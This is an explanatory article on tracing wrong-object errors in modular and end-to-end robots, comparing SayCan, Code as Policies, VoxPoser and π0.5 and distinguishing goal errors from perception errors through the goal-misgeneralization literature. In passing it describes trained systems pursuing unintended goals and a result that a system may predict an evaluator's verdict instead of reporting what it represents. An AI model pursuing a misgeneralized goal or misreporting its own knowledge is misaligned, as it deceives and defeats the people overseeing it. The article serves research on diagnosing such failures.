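# Tracing Wrong-Object Errors in Modular and End-to-End Robots

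## Wrong-object errors and two ways to build a robot that follows instructions

Instruction-following robots take a request in ordinary language, such as "put the cup in the sink", and carry it out with an arm, a gripper and one or more cameras. To do this, the robot must link words in the instruction to things it perceives, which is called *grounding*. A phrase's *referent* is the object in the scene that the phrase refers to. If the robot acts on some other object, it commits a *referent error*. These errors are easy to notice but can be hard to explain, and how hard depends largely on how the robot is built.

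Take an invented example. A marker and a screwdriver lie side by side on a workbench. Someone tells a robot to fetch the marker. The robot drives over, closes its gripper on the screwdriver and delivers it. At least five different faults could produce this outcome:

- The robot misread the words, and took "marker" to mean some sort of marking tool.
- The words came through intact, but the robot's plan named the wrong object: "pick up the screwdriver".
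- The plan was right, but the object detector put the label "marker" on the screwdriver.
- The label was right, but the robot computed the marker's position a few centimetres off, where the screwdriver was.
- Everything up to the grasp was right, and then the arm slipped, pushed the marker aside and closed on its neighbour.

All five count as referent errors because the definition depends only on which object the robot acted on. But they need different repairs, since a better language model won't fix a loose gripper.

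The list also applies only to robots that have a plan, a detector and a computed position, as modular pipelines do. A *modular pipeline* consists of separate components (a planner, a detector, a controller) that pass readable outputs to one another. An *interface* is the point where one component passes its output to the next. A typical output is an object label with a bounding box, the rectangle that marks where the object is in the image. In robotics, a *policy* is whatever turns observations into actions. An *end-to-end policy* is a single trained network that maps images and an instruction to robot actions, without having to produce a readable output in between. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes pipelines as the earlier approach. Pipeline designers kept the language and vision models separate from the policies that moved the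 robot, which worked for a limited set of tasks but generalised poorly beyond it. End-to-end training was a response to that limit.

In practice the border between the two designs is less tidy than the definitions suggest, and a well-known pipeline shows why.

### SayCan: a readable plan on top of a network

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system for a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed library of skills, each of which is a short behaviour with a short description, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table".

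A language model left to write its own plan might propose calling a cleaner or fetching a vacuum that the robot does not own. SayCan therefore never asks for free text. It gives the language model the instruction and asks, for every skill in the library, how probable that skill's description is as the next line of the plan. This measures usefulness. Then a second model, the *value function*, estimates from the robot's current situation how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot tries it now. This measures feasibility. SayCan multiplies the two numbers:

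$$p(c_i \mid i, s, \ell_\pi) \;\propto\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $s$ the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$. The left side is the probability that the skill makes progress on the instruction. The last factor is the language model's score, and the factor before it is the value function's estimate of the probability that the skill will run to completion. The formula assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability that it was the right skill to choose.

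The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill's description to the language model's prompt, and scores the whole library again. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

Some invented numbers show how this plays out at the workbench. The robot has arrived and is choosing its next step.

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the marker | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
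| pick up the screwdriver | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| pick up the sponge (none in view) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| done | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The marker scores much higher, even though the screwdriver is easier to grasp. Now suppose a rag covers half of the marker, and the value function's raw output for picking it up drops from 0.41 to 0.21. For picking skills, Ahn and colleagues rescale the raw output so that 0.2 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1. The marker's feasibility therefore falls from 0.70 to about 0.03, and its product falls to 0.02. The screwdriver's product is still 0.045, so the robot will announce "pick up the screwdriver" and do so.

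That is a referent error, and it is fairly easy to trace because the log contains both scores for every skill. The language model's scores still favored the marker by twelve to one, but the value function's scores reversed the ranking.

The harder case comes after SayCan has chosen a skill such as "pick up the marker", when the robot has to tell the marker from the screwdriver and move its arm towards it. Ahn and colleagues use one network for all picking. A text encoder turns the skill's description into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, which adjusts the layers that process the camera image. The network then outputs a movement of the arm and gripper. The team trained it to imitate 68,000 demonstrations by human operators, plus 12,000 successful episodes that the robots had collected on their own. No step in this process uses an object detector or produces a bounding box.

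So a referent error can arise inside the skill, where the readable plan doesn't show it. The log would then list four correct steps (find the marker, pick up the marker, bring it to you, done), but the user would be holding a screwdriver. Little else in the system would catch the mistake. The robot drives to object locations that the team assumed were known and follows a script to put objects down, so neither step depends on which object is in the gripper. The researchers' tally of planning errors, which divides them between the language model and the value functions, has no category for this one.

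SayCan uses a modular system to choose a named skill, then carries out that skill end-to-end. Whether a log can be used to determine what happened to the marker depends on whether the fault occurred in choosing the skill or in carrying it out.

### Programs that call a detector

In other pipelines, the readable part extends closer to the robot's movements. In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes a short program for each instruction. The prompt contains a few worked examples followed by the instruction as a Python comment, and the model continues with code. The system checks the code for a few unsafe constructs and then runs it. The program can call functions that move the arm and functions that wrap an *open-vocabulary detector*, a vision model that accepts any phrase and returns the matching regions of the image.

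The language model in this design never receives the picture. In many of the examples, it works from a list of object names, such as "blue bowl, red block, red bowl, blue block", and matches descriptions to it. For "sea-colored block" it returns the blue block, and for "the left most block" it writes further code to look up and compare the blocks' positions.

Four invented lines in the same spirit would fetch the marker:

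```
boxes  = detect(image, "marker")           # (1) wrong phrase, or wrong thing boxed
target = max(boxes, key=lambda b: b.score) # (2) wrong box chosen
point  = to_3d(target, depth_image)        # (3) right box, wrong position
robot.grasp(point)                         # (4) right position, wrong object gripped
```

The referent can get lost on any of these four lines. On line 1, the language model might write "tool" instead of "marker", or the detector might draw its box around the screwdriver even when given the right phrase. On line 2, suppose the detector returns two boxes, one on the screwdriver with a score of 0.44 and one on the marker with 0.41. The program takes the higher score and selects the screwdriver. On line 3, the depth camera may return the distance of whatever lies behind a thin object, which shifts the computed point. On line 4, the arm can slip.

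This design is useful for diagnosis because each line records its output, whether a phrase, a set of boxes with scores, a choice, or a point in space. A person with a photograph of the bench can check these outputs in order and stop at the first wrong one. People could still disagree about the cause of an error. One person could fairly blame the two-box failure on the detector, for scoring a screwdriver above a marker, and another could blame the program, for trusting a margin of 0.03, but both would be referring to the same recorded numbers.

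Real systems have longer chains. In *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which is built on the same idea, the generated code calls a detector, which returns a box. A second model traces the outline of the object inside the box, a third tracks that outline through the video, and the depth image turns it into a three-dimensional shape. The code then fills a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells with values, high near the thing to reach and low near things to avoid. A motion planner searches for a path through the high values and replans five times a second. Replanning helps if someone moves the marker, but presumably not if the first box enclosed the screwdriver, since the tracker would keep following the screwdriver.

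Huang and colleagues also sorted their system's errors by component. A *specification error* comes from the module that sets the costs or parameters for the motion planner, a *perception error* from the perception module, and a *dynamics error* from the model that predicts how things move. (Their "perception error" refers to a faulty module, which is narrower than the sense used below.) One baseline in the comparison used a single network to turn the camera image directly into a map of costs. Because it had no separate perception module, the researchers counted that network's errors as specification errors. The same confusion of marker and screwdriver would therefore have counted as a perception error in one system and a specification error in the other, only because one had a separate perception module.

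Generated code also doesn't guarantee that every step down to the arm's motion is readable. Liang and colleagues give a function that puts one named object on another, and they suggest implementing it with CLIPort, a trained network that takes the object's name and an image and predicts where to grasp. Kawaharazuka and colleagues classify CLIPort as an early end-to-end model. A program that calls it can fail in the same way as SayCan, with the code naming the marker correctly but the network directing the arm to the screwdriver. A useful test for any pipeline is to check what the last readable call passes on. Somebody can check whether coordinates fall on the marker, but if the call passes a word, a later step that can't be read still has to do part of the grounding.

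Researchers continue to develop code-writing pipelines. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists several successors to Code as Policies, including one that compiles the generated programs into behaviour trees, a structured format for robot control. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation from images and text, still calls physical grounding the central bottleneck when code controls a robot, because code is discrete and symbolic, unlike the physical world.

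### One network from image to movement

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, works without such a program. Designers usually start from a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, and train it further to output robot actions. Kawaharazuka and colleagues define a VLA as a system that takes images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates control commands. They explicitly exclude systems whose top level only selects from a set of ready-made skills. Their definition excludes SayCan as a whole, though its picking network alone would seem to qualify.

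The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a convenient example. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, but outside researchers still study π0.5. One such study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), describes its parts: an image encoder with 400 million parameters, a language model with 2.6 billion, and a network of 300 million, the *action expert*, that produces movement.

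If told to fetch the marker, π0.5 would go through roughly these steps. The network cuts the camera images into patches. It converts the patches, the words of the instruction and readings such as joint angles into one long sequence of tokens, the units such networks process. From this sequence it first generates a short subtask in text, such as "pick up the marker". The action expert then starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into an *action chunk*, a short stretch of future movement.

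The method behind the refinement is *flow matching*. In training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ and a sample of pure noise $x_0$ and mix them in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network receives the mixture, the images, and the text, and learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, when there is no demonstration, the network starts with noise, predicts a direction, takes a small step along it, and repeats.

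The output is a table with 18 or 19 numbers for each moment, depending on the robot: target poses for the arms, grippers and torso, and velocities for the wheeled base. The robot receives these targets 50 times a second, and simple controllers track them, with no separate trajectory planner or collision check. The table includes the gripper's target position but no label such as "marker", so if that position is over the screwdriver, the table doesn't show why.

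No step in this sequence is dedicated to deciding which patch of the image is the marker. Wulff and Cangelosi note that the model has no dedicated grounding module when it runs. Whatever grounding happens is implicit in the representations that the VLM learned in its original training and later training on robot data. The action expert draws on those representations in layer after layer through attention, the mechanism by which one part of such a network uses information from another. An engineer can record all of the internal activity, but the result is a very large quantity of unlabeled numbers rather than a box that either surrounds the marker or doesn't.

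One might object that the subtask text is an interface. To some extent it is. Black and colleagues write the model as a product of two parts:

$$\pi_\theta(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ the user's instruction, $\hat\ell$ the subtask text and $a$ the action chunk. The actions depend on the subtask text and not on the original instruction. If the text reads "pick up the screwdriver", then the mistake happened before any movement began, and the text is good evidence of it.

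But if the text reads "pick up the marker", then, as with SayCan's log, the words are right but the network still has to find the object they refer to. The text is also optional. Black and colleagues tested a variant that was trained on subtask examples but, when it ran, took the user's instruction directly and wrote no subtask. It ranked second in their comparison, behind the full version. The version that many outsiders can run also has no subtask text to inspect. According to LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, a page from an open-source robotics library, the public release covers action generation and leaves out subtask prediction. This is why an end-to-end policy is defined as having no *required* readable output. Some policies do name their target or draw a box around it before they act, but the arm can move without that output.

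### Two questions about the screwdriver

An observer who knows the instruction can count referent errors in either kind of system. For π0.5, Black and colleagues report a "language following rate", which is how often the robot selects the object named in the command, separately from how often it gets that object to the right place. A robot that picks the marker and drops it does well on the first measure and badly on the second. The language following rate measures how often the robot picks the screwdriver instead of the marker, but not the cause of the error.

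Asking why the robot took the wrong object raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is where the error entered: in the reading of the words, the plan, the detector, the position, the grasp, or somewhere inside a network that has no such parts. The second is what kind of error it was. In a *goal error*, the system perceives the scene correctly but aims at the wrong object. For example, it identifies both the marker and the screwdriver but goes for the screwdriver, perhaps because nearly every fetching task in its training ended with a tool. (AI safety researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal.) In a *perception error*, the system aims at the right kind of object but misidentifies another object as one, such as when it tries to fetch a marker and mistakes the screwdriver for it.

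In the four-line program, the text and boxes distinguish the two kinds of error. "Screwdriver" in line 1 with correct boxes points to a goal error, while "marker" with a box around the screwdriver points to a perception error. SayCan with the rag on the bench is less clear. The plan names the screwdriver, which looks like a wrong goal, but the cause is that the value function assigned the half-hidden marker almost no chance of success. The log shows where the error occurred, but which kind it was is open to dispute. When π0.5 runs without subtask text, the ordinary record consists of camera images, an instruction and a table of joint targets, and either kind of error would explain it equally well.

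## When picking the wrong object counts as having the wrong goal

A robot that smoothly delivers a screwdriver when someone asked for a marker looks like a case of goal misgeneralization, since it stays competent but seems to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers contrast this with *capability misgeneralization*, in which a system in new conditions stops doing anything sensible. These terms correspond poorly to the two kinds of referent error, goal errors and perception errors. Under the published definitions, a robot that mistakes a screwdriver for a marker and delivers it competently can count as having the wrong goal, even though its error was in perception.

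### Competent behaviour towards the wrong thing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn to play simple video games by trial and error, with a reward for success. In one game, the character has to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. They call the reward used in training the *intended objective* and the reward that the behaviour appears to optimise the *behavioral objective*.

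They borrowed a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to make "appears to optimise" computable. The test compares two descriptions of a recorded path $\tau$, one treating it as the path of an *agent* and the other as the path of a *device*. An agent heads for a goal, while a device is a fixed table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left".

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R) \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

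The first sum adds up, over possible goals $R$, the probability that something pursuing $R$ would produce the path, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand, $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$. The second sum does the same for reaction tables $d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths, $p_{\rm agt}$ is larger than $p_{\rm dev}$.

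Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They constructed four kinds of path by rule, without training a network, and computed both sums. The two middle columns below hold negative log-probabilities, so a smaller number means a better fit.

| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
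| Straight to the usual place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it happens on one memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly identifies the third path as the only one without a goal. But in the grid, neither sum includes an agent that wants the right thing and mistakes something else for it, which is the possibility that matters for the marker. The agents in the first sum know exactly which square they are on, as do those in the original experiment by Orseau and colleagues. The test can therefore classify a mistaken agent only as wanting something different or as a device.

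Another of the team's experiments is more like the workbench case. They trained a network to find a randomly placed yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it could match the colour or the shape but not both. It went to the gem 89% of the time (102 trials, not counting occasions when the red line lay in its way). Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization if the network was meant to collect lines. Their definition doesn't require knowing whether the network learned to seek yellow things, or learned to seek lines and mistook the yellow gem for one. When they introduce the coin example, their leading case of a wrong goal, they themselves suggest a perceptual explanation, that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position.

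In the workbench example, the reward is 1 for delivering the marker and 0 otherwise, and the bench differs from anything in the robot's training. The arm moves straight to the screwdriver, grips it and brings it over. The definition classifies this as goal misgeneralization because the reward is 0 and the path is far more probable for something heading for the screwdriver than for an arbitrary table of reactions. But the arm would have followed the same path, and the classification would have been the same, if the robot had wanted the marker and mislabelled the screwdriver. The definition establishes that the robot was competent but doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong label.

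In other cases it doesn't settle whether the robot had the wrong goal. If the bench looks just like the training scenes, the error isn't a failure to generalise. A single fetch also fits "get the screwdriver", "get the object on the left" and "get the shinier object" about equally well, so the inferred goal depends on the weights $\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$ someone chose beforehand. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are generally hard to define, and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments.

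### Could the system have done the right thing?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition that looks more helpful. Under its definition, goal misgeneralization requires that the model's behaviour in the new setting doesn't fit the intended goal, that it does fit some other goal, and that the model still has the capabilities the intended goal needs. If the model couldn't have pursued the intended goal, the paper calls the result a capability failure.

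The meaning of "capability" therefore matters, and they describe their account of it as provisional. A model is capable of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there in little time compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording the prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. A goal is a capability that the model exhibits without any tuning. This account doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

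To apply the test to the marker, engineers might record 20 demonstrations of someone fetching it from this bench and train the robot's network on them (the numbers here are invented). If the robot then fetches the marker reliably, it already had the capability, and the original error was goal misgeneralization. If it needs 20,000 demonstrations, about as many as an untrained network would, the error was a capability failure. If it needs 2,000, the test is inconclusive because the definition sets no threshold for "quickly". The test probably also credits vision-language-action models with capabilities too easily. They start from a network that has already learned a great deal about household objects, so they should learn most things about markers faster than an untrained network would.

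If a robot succeeds after 20 demonstrations, we still can't tell what the demonstrations changed. They may have taught the network to prefer markers, or they may have improved its ability to visually distinguish two thin objects with plastic handles. If an experimenter can recover the correct target without retraining, that is better evidence that the network could already distinguish them.

A visual fault can count as a goal failure if the agent still behaves coherently but goes to a different object. The examples of capability failure in this literature can obscure this, because several of them start with vision. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they class this as capability misgeneralization. It belongs in that category because the agent stopped behaving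 coherently, not because the fault was visual. In slides for a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues also illustrate capability failure with a visual fault, in an agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast.

A newer formal definition has the same feature. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) say that an agent goal-misgeneralizes if it acts optimally for the training objective under all the training conditions but, under new ones, acts optimally for some other objective and very badly for the original. Their framework assumes that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, in a narrow sense of "observes". In one of their examples, a drone observes its camera feed but has to infer the size and shape of the objects in front of it, which are *latent*. The framework therefore allows a robot to mislabel a screwdriver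 as a marker, because that is a wrong inference about something latent. But if the robot does so every time, its behaviour is optimal for the objective "when asked for a marker, bring the screwdriver", so it again counts as having the wrong goal.

### A planner where the distinction is definite

In some systems, the goal and the capabilities are in separate pieces of software. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of a system that plans with two learned models. The *transition model*, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state of the world from the last state and the action taken. The *reward model*, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the reward for a state. The system predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, scores the results and carries out the best sequence.

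A workbench robot built this way might have a poor transition model, which predicts that the gripper will close on an object when it will actually knock the object over. Better training data for that model would make the robot less clumsy. The robot might instead have a biased reward model that scores "screwdriver delivered" above "marker delivered". A better transition model could then make matters worse, as Ngo and colleagues point out for the general case, because the robot would plan more competently towards the wrong result. Whether the robot has a wrong goal or lacks capability therefore determines which model to fix and what happens if someone fixes the other one.

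In the example, both models receive a description of the bench, the state $s_t$, that already identifies the marker correctly. Real systems have to construct that description. PlaNet, the published system that Ngo and colleagues discuss next, does this with a third learned model, $q(s_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t})$, which estimates the current state from past observations and actions. If this model mislabelled a screwdriver as the marker, the robot would deliver the screwdriver even if the transition model were accurate and the reward model gave its highest score to "marker delivered". This looks like a plain perception error only if someone can read the state and check what it contains. PlaNet's states are learned numbers, and Ngo and colleagues note that it is unclear which representations its policies learned.

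Shah and colleagues give a simpler case, in which an assistant learns to book flights by watching a customer's choices. The assistant describes every flight by three fixed features (cost, number of stops, and whether it flies at night) and learns only how much weight to give each. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2, which also fit the past bookings, and then picks expensive night flights. This is clearly a wrong goal, because the features are correct by construction and only the weights could be wrong. Likewise, if a robot had perfect object labels, all its mistaken choices of target would be goal errors.

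The π0.5 model, as its developers describe it, has no separate transition model or reward model. Ngo and colleagues leave open to what extent single networks of this general kind plan towards goals they represent internally.

### Swapping two labels

A small model shows why the robot's choices can't separate the two errors. Let $p(x)$ be the label that the system gives to object $x$, and let $g(i)$ be the label it looks for when it receives instruction $i$. The system picks the object for which

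$$p(x) = g(i).$$

Let $\sigma$ be the operation that swaps "marker" with "screwdriver" and leaves every other label alone. Applying it twice restores the original labels. Now take two faulty robots. Robot A sets the right target but labels objects wrongly, so it uses $\sigma(p(x))$ in place of $p(x)$. Robot B labels objects correctly but sets the wrong target, so it uses $\sigma(g(i))$ in place of $g(i)$. Robot A picks the object for which

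$$\sigma(p(x)) = g(i).$$

Apply $\sigma$ to both sides. On the left the two swaps cancel, which leaves

$$p(x) = \sigma(g(i)),$$

and this is Robot B's rule.

| Instruction | A looks for | A picks | B looks for | B picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch the marker | "marker" | screwdriver | "screwdriver" | screwdriver |
| fetch the screwdriver | "screwdriver" | marker | "marker" | marker |
| fetch the sponge | "sponge" | sponge | "sponge" | sponge |

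Robot A makes a perception error and Robot B makes a goal error, but they pick the same object for every fetch instruction and every arrangement of the bench. More trials of this kind therefore can't show which error a robot makes. Even a perfect record doesn't rule out the errors, since a robot with both would never pick the wrong object.

The result depends on the fault being a consistent swap. Suppose the robot mislabels the screwdriver only in dim light. In this model $g$ depends only on the instruction, so no choice of $g$ can reproduce an error that varies with the lighting, and the fault must be in $p$. That reasoning is sound for the four-line program, where the language model writes "marker" without receiving the image. It is weaker for an end-to-end policy, because whatever sets the target inside the network may also depend on the image, including the lighting.

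A second use of $p$ that bypasses $g$ distinguishes the two robots. For example, someone could point at the marker and ask the robot to name it. Robot A would answer "screwdriver" and Robot B would answer "marker". A request to list everything on the bench would distinguish them only if the robot gave a position for each name or the bench held only one of the two objects. Otherwise both robots would list the same two names, because Robot A has swapped the labels without losing either.

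The other way to tell Robot A from Robot B is to inspect the phrase and box recorded at the interface. This would also work in the four-line program.

Asking questions works only if the robot's answers and movements depend on the same labelling. A single network might name the marker correctly in its language output while its arm movements depend on a poorer representation. A correct answer would then show that the network can identify the marker, but not that it did so when it moved.

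A system trained to answer questions may not report what it has represented. Friedl and colleagues consider systems trained by rewarding answers that an evaluator judges correct, where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. They prove that a training method that doesn't favour one equally capable system over another may then produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own best guess. This hardly matters for a marker in plain view, because the two answers are the same. It could matter for a half-hidden marker in a grainy photograph, which a person labelling the picture might well get wrong. The theorem concerns idealised systems that act optimally under any change of conditions, so it shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often a real robot's answers would mislead.

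### Preferences and planning errors

The label swap resembles a known result about people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer can work out what someone wants from what they do, if that person may be irrational in unknown ways. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* $P$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = P(R)$.

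Any reward function at all can fit any behaviour. One simply chooses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. That is a cheap trick, but a second construction is more troubling. Define the negative of a planner by $(-P)(R) = P(-R)$. Then

$$(-P)(-R) = P(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who wants $R$ and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of $R$ and pursues it perfectly backwards, because the two negations cancel, as the two swaps did.

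Preferring the simpler explanation fails, and most of the paper is about why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. The backwards pair is about as simple as the sensible one, since adding two minus signs takes only a few more symbols. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest, such as the planner that ignores its reward, together with a reward of zero everywhere. More observation doesn't help either, because they already assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the behaviour. They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation can't supply.

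An expert's reward function can be hard to identify from behaviour even when the expert is rational, and irrationality makes it harder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts an older result by Abbeel and Ng, who showed that a learner can imitate an expert's behaviour without identifying the expert's reward function. It also cites recent work that identifies the reward exactly under an added condition, such as knowing in advance a policy whose expected reward is zero.

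The conclusion carries over to the robot, since a robot that confuses markers with screwdrivers is one kind of irrational planner. (Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs among the human limits they have in mind.) Its behaviour fits both a sound planner that wants the screwdriver and a confused planner that wants the marker. But their setup has no separate stage for perception. The planner works with states of the world that the theory takes as given, and mislabelling, clumsiness and bad planning would all end up in $P$. So the theorem is about distinguishing what the robot wants from everything else that produces its behaviour, and we need the label swap to say anything about perception in particular.

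Their result is stronger than the label swap in one respect. The label swap covers only fetch instructions, so a question about the object on the left gets around it. In their framework, a spoken answer is also behaviour, and some perverse combination of planner and reward will fit it too. Anyone who treats the robot's answer as decisive therefore assumes that the labels behind the answer also guide the arm. This seems reasonable for many pipelines, but the assumption comes from knowledge of the robot's design rather than observation of its behaviour.

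The theorem also assumes an observer who can't look inside the system. An engineer with a log of phrases and boxes has evidence that this observer lacks, so the theorem gives no reason to think the marker problem is unsolvable for a system with readable interfaces.

### Does a modular design settle the matter?

Robots A and B are built as pipelines, so reading the phrase and the box is enough to trace every referent error. But modularity is not sufficient by itself. This method works because everyone already agrees that the phrase is supposed to name the requested object and that the detector is supposed to box whatever the phrase names.

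Formal schemes for assigning blame rely on this kind of agreement. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) treats a robot that navigates by spoken or written directions as four capabilities: perception, memory, planning and decision. Its method requires a *test oracle* for each one, a procedure that checks whether that capability did its work correctly. The method then attributes each failure to exactly one capability, even if several oracles report errors. To write an oracle for perception, someone must first decide what perception should have produced. Where components depend on each other so closely that no single one is responsible (*component entanglement*), even good oracles might not justify blaming only one.

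People can disagree about whether SayCan had the wrong goal in the example of the rag-covered marker. If the arm really would fail to grasp the half-hidden marker 97 times in 100, then the value function's estimate of 0.03 is correct. The language model also correctly favoured the marker. Both components met their specifications, but the robot still fetched the screwdriver because multiplying the two scores can favour an easy wrong object over a difficult right one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a related problem in planners that propose their own targets. To judge a target, the planner has to estimate whether and how it could get there, which is itself a capability. Correcting false estimates of this sort therefore reduces both capability failures and wrong goals.

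Even when we know which component failed, it can be unclear whether it misperceived the object or had the wrong goal. Suppose the log shows that the phrase was "marker" and the detector put its box on the screwdriver, so the pipeline made a perception error. Suppose also that the marker was always the most prominent pen-like object in the detector's training photographs, and the detector learned to find the most prominent pen-like object. On this bench, the screwdriver is roughly pen-shaped and is longer and brighter than the marker, so the detector picks it and boxes it accurately. This could be described as misperceiving the screwdriver, or as perceiving everything well but looking for the wrong thing.

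The algebra repeats itself at this level. Many open-vocabulary detectors turn the phrase into a vector $v$ and each region of the image into a vector $u$, and score the match by the product $u \cdot v$. If $Q$ is any rotation of the space that these vectors live in, then

$$(Qu) \cdot v = u \cdot (Q^{\top} v).$$

Rotating all the image vectors gives exactly the same scores as rotating all the word vectors the opposite way. So we can't always tell from the detector's boxes whether the fault is in how it represents objects or in how it represents the word "marker".

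Shah and colleagues apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to an image classifier that other researchers had trained to tell wolves from huskies. The wolf photographs used in training all had snow in them, and the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow. They list its intended goal as detecting wolves, its misgeneralized goal as detecting snow, and its intact capability as detecting features in images. By that reasoning, the pen-finding detector has a wrong goal, and the same event is a perception error in the robot and goal misgeneralization in the detector.

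Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, finds such cases less clear. The review discusses another, a system that learned to call skin lesions malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. One could say that it competently pursues the wrong goal, or equally that it has failed at its task, since it can't competently predict malignancy in more varied photographs. Hadshar concludes that the two kinds of misgeneralization are often hard to tell apart in practice, and adds that the published examples demonstrate only behaviour, not which goal, if any, a system has learned.

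An engineer might reply that none of this matters for repair. The detector put the box on the screwdriver, so the detector needs work, and a better one will fix the robot whether the fault is one of seeing or of seeking. This is a good reply as far as it goes. If a replacement is available, the engineer can install it, run the same request again and check the box. The regress stops at the level where someone is prepared to replace the whole part.

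It is less satisfactory if the engineer has to retrain the detector and choose the data. Adding photographs of markers on their own wouldn't help, because "the most prominent pen-like thing" would still pick out the marker in each one. The detector needs photographs in which a marker lies beside something longer and brighter. The coin game suggests how much the choice of data can matter. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on 100,000 varied levels and still ran past the coin when its position had never changed in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. To choose the right photographs, the engineer needs some idea of what the detector learned to look for. An end-to-end policy has no separate detector to replace.

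## Failure counts from the logs of modular systems

Several research teams have traced batches of failed runs to individual components and published the totals. These totals show which components fail most often, but they are less useful for explaining referent errors, because the teams rarely counted those separately and their categories seldom distinguish goal errors from perception errors.

### Early tallies

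Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan, the robot that multiplies a language model's score by a value function's, 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Three people judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction, and three people watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task. Each plan or task counted as a success if two of the three said it was. The plan was right 84% of the time, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time.

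The team attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions. If this split covers the 16% of runs with a wrong plan, the language model caused the wrong plan in about 10% of all runs and the value functions in about 6%. The gap between 84% and 74% consists of runs in which the plan was right but the robot failed to carry it out. These would include runs in which the robot planned to pick up the marker but gripped the screwdriver, and runs in which it dropped the object.

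SayCan's plans were right for all 15 instructions that tested abstract verbs, such as "restock the rice chips on the far counter", but for only 10 of the 15 that tested abstract nouns, such as "bring me a fruit". Ahn and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of candidates, since the robot had 15 objects and 5 locations to choose from but only 6 verbs. SayCan also had trouble with requests like a drink with caffeine, where the language model has to infer which object is meant. If the model names the wrong drink in the plan, the mistake is close to a pure goal error and is visible in the log.

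A component's share of the errors doesn't measure how much it helps. The value functions caused roughly 6% of runs to go wrong, but when the team removed them and let the language model choose alone, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%.

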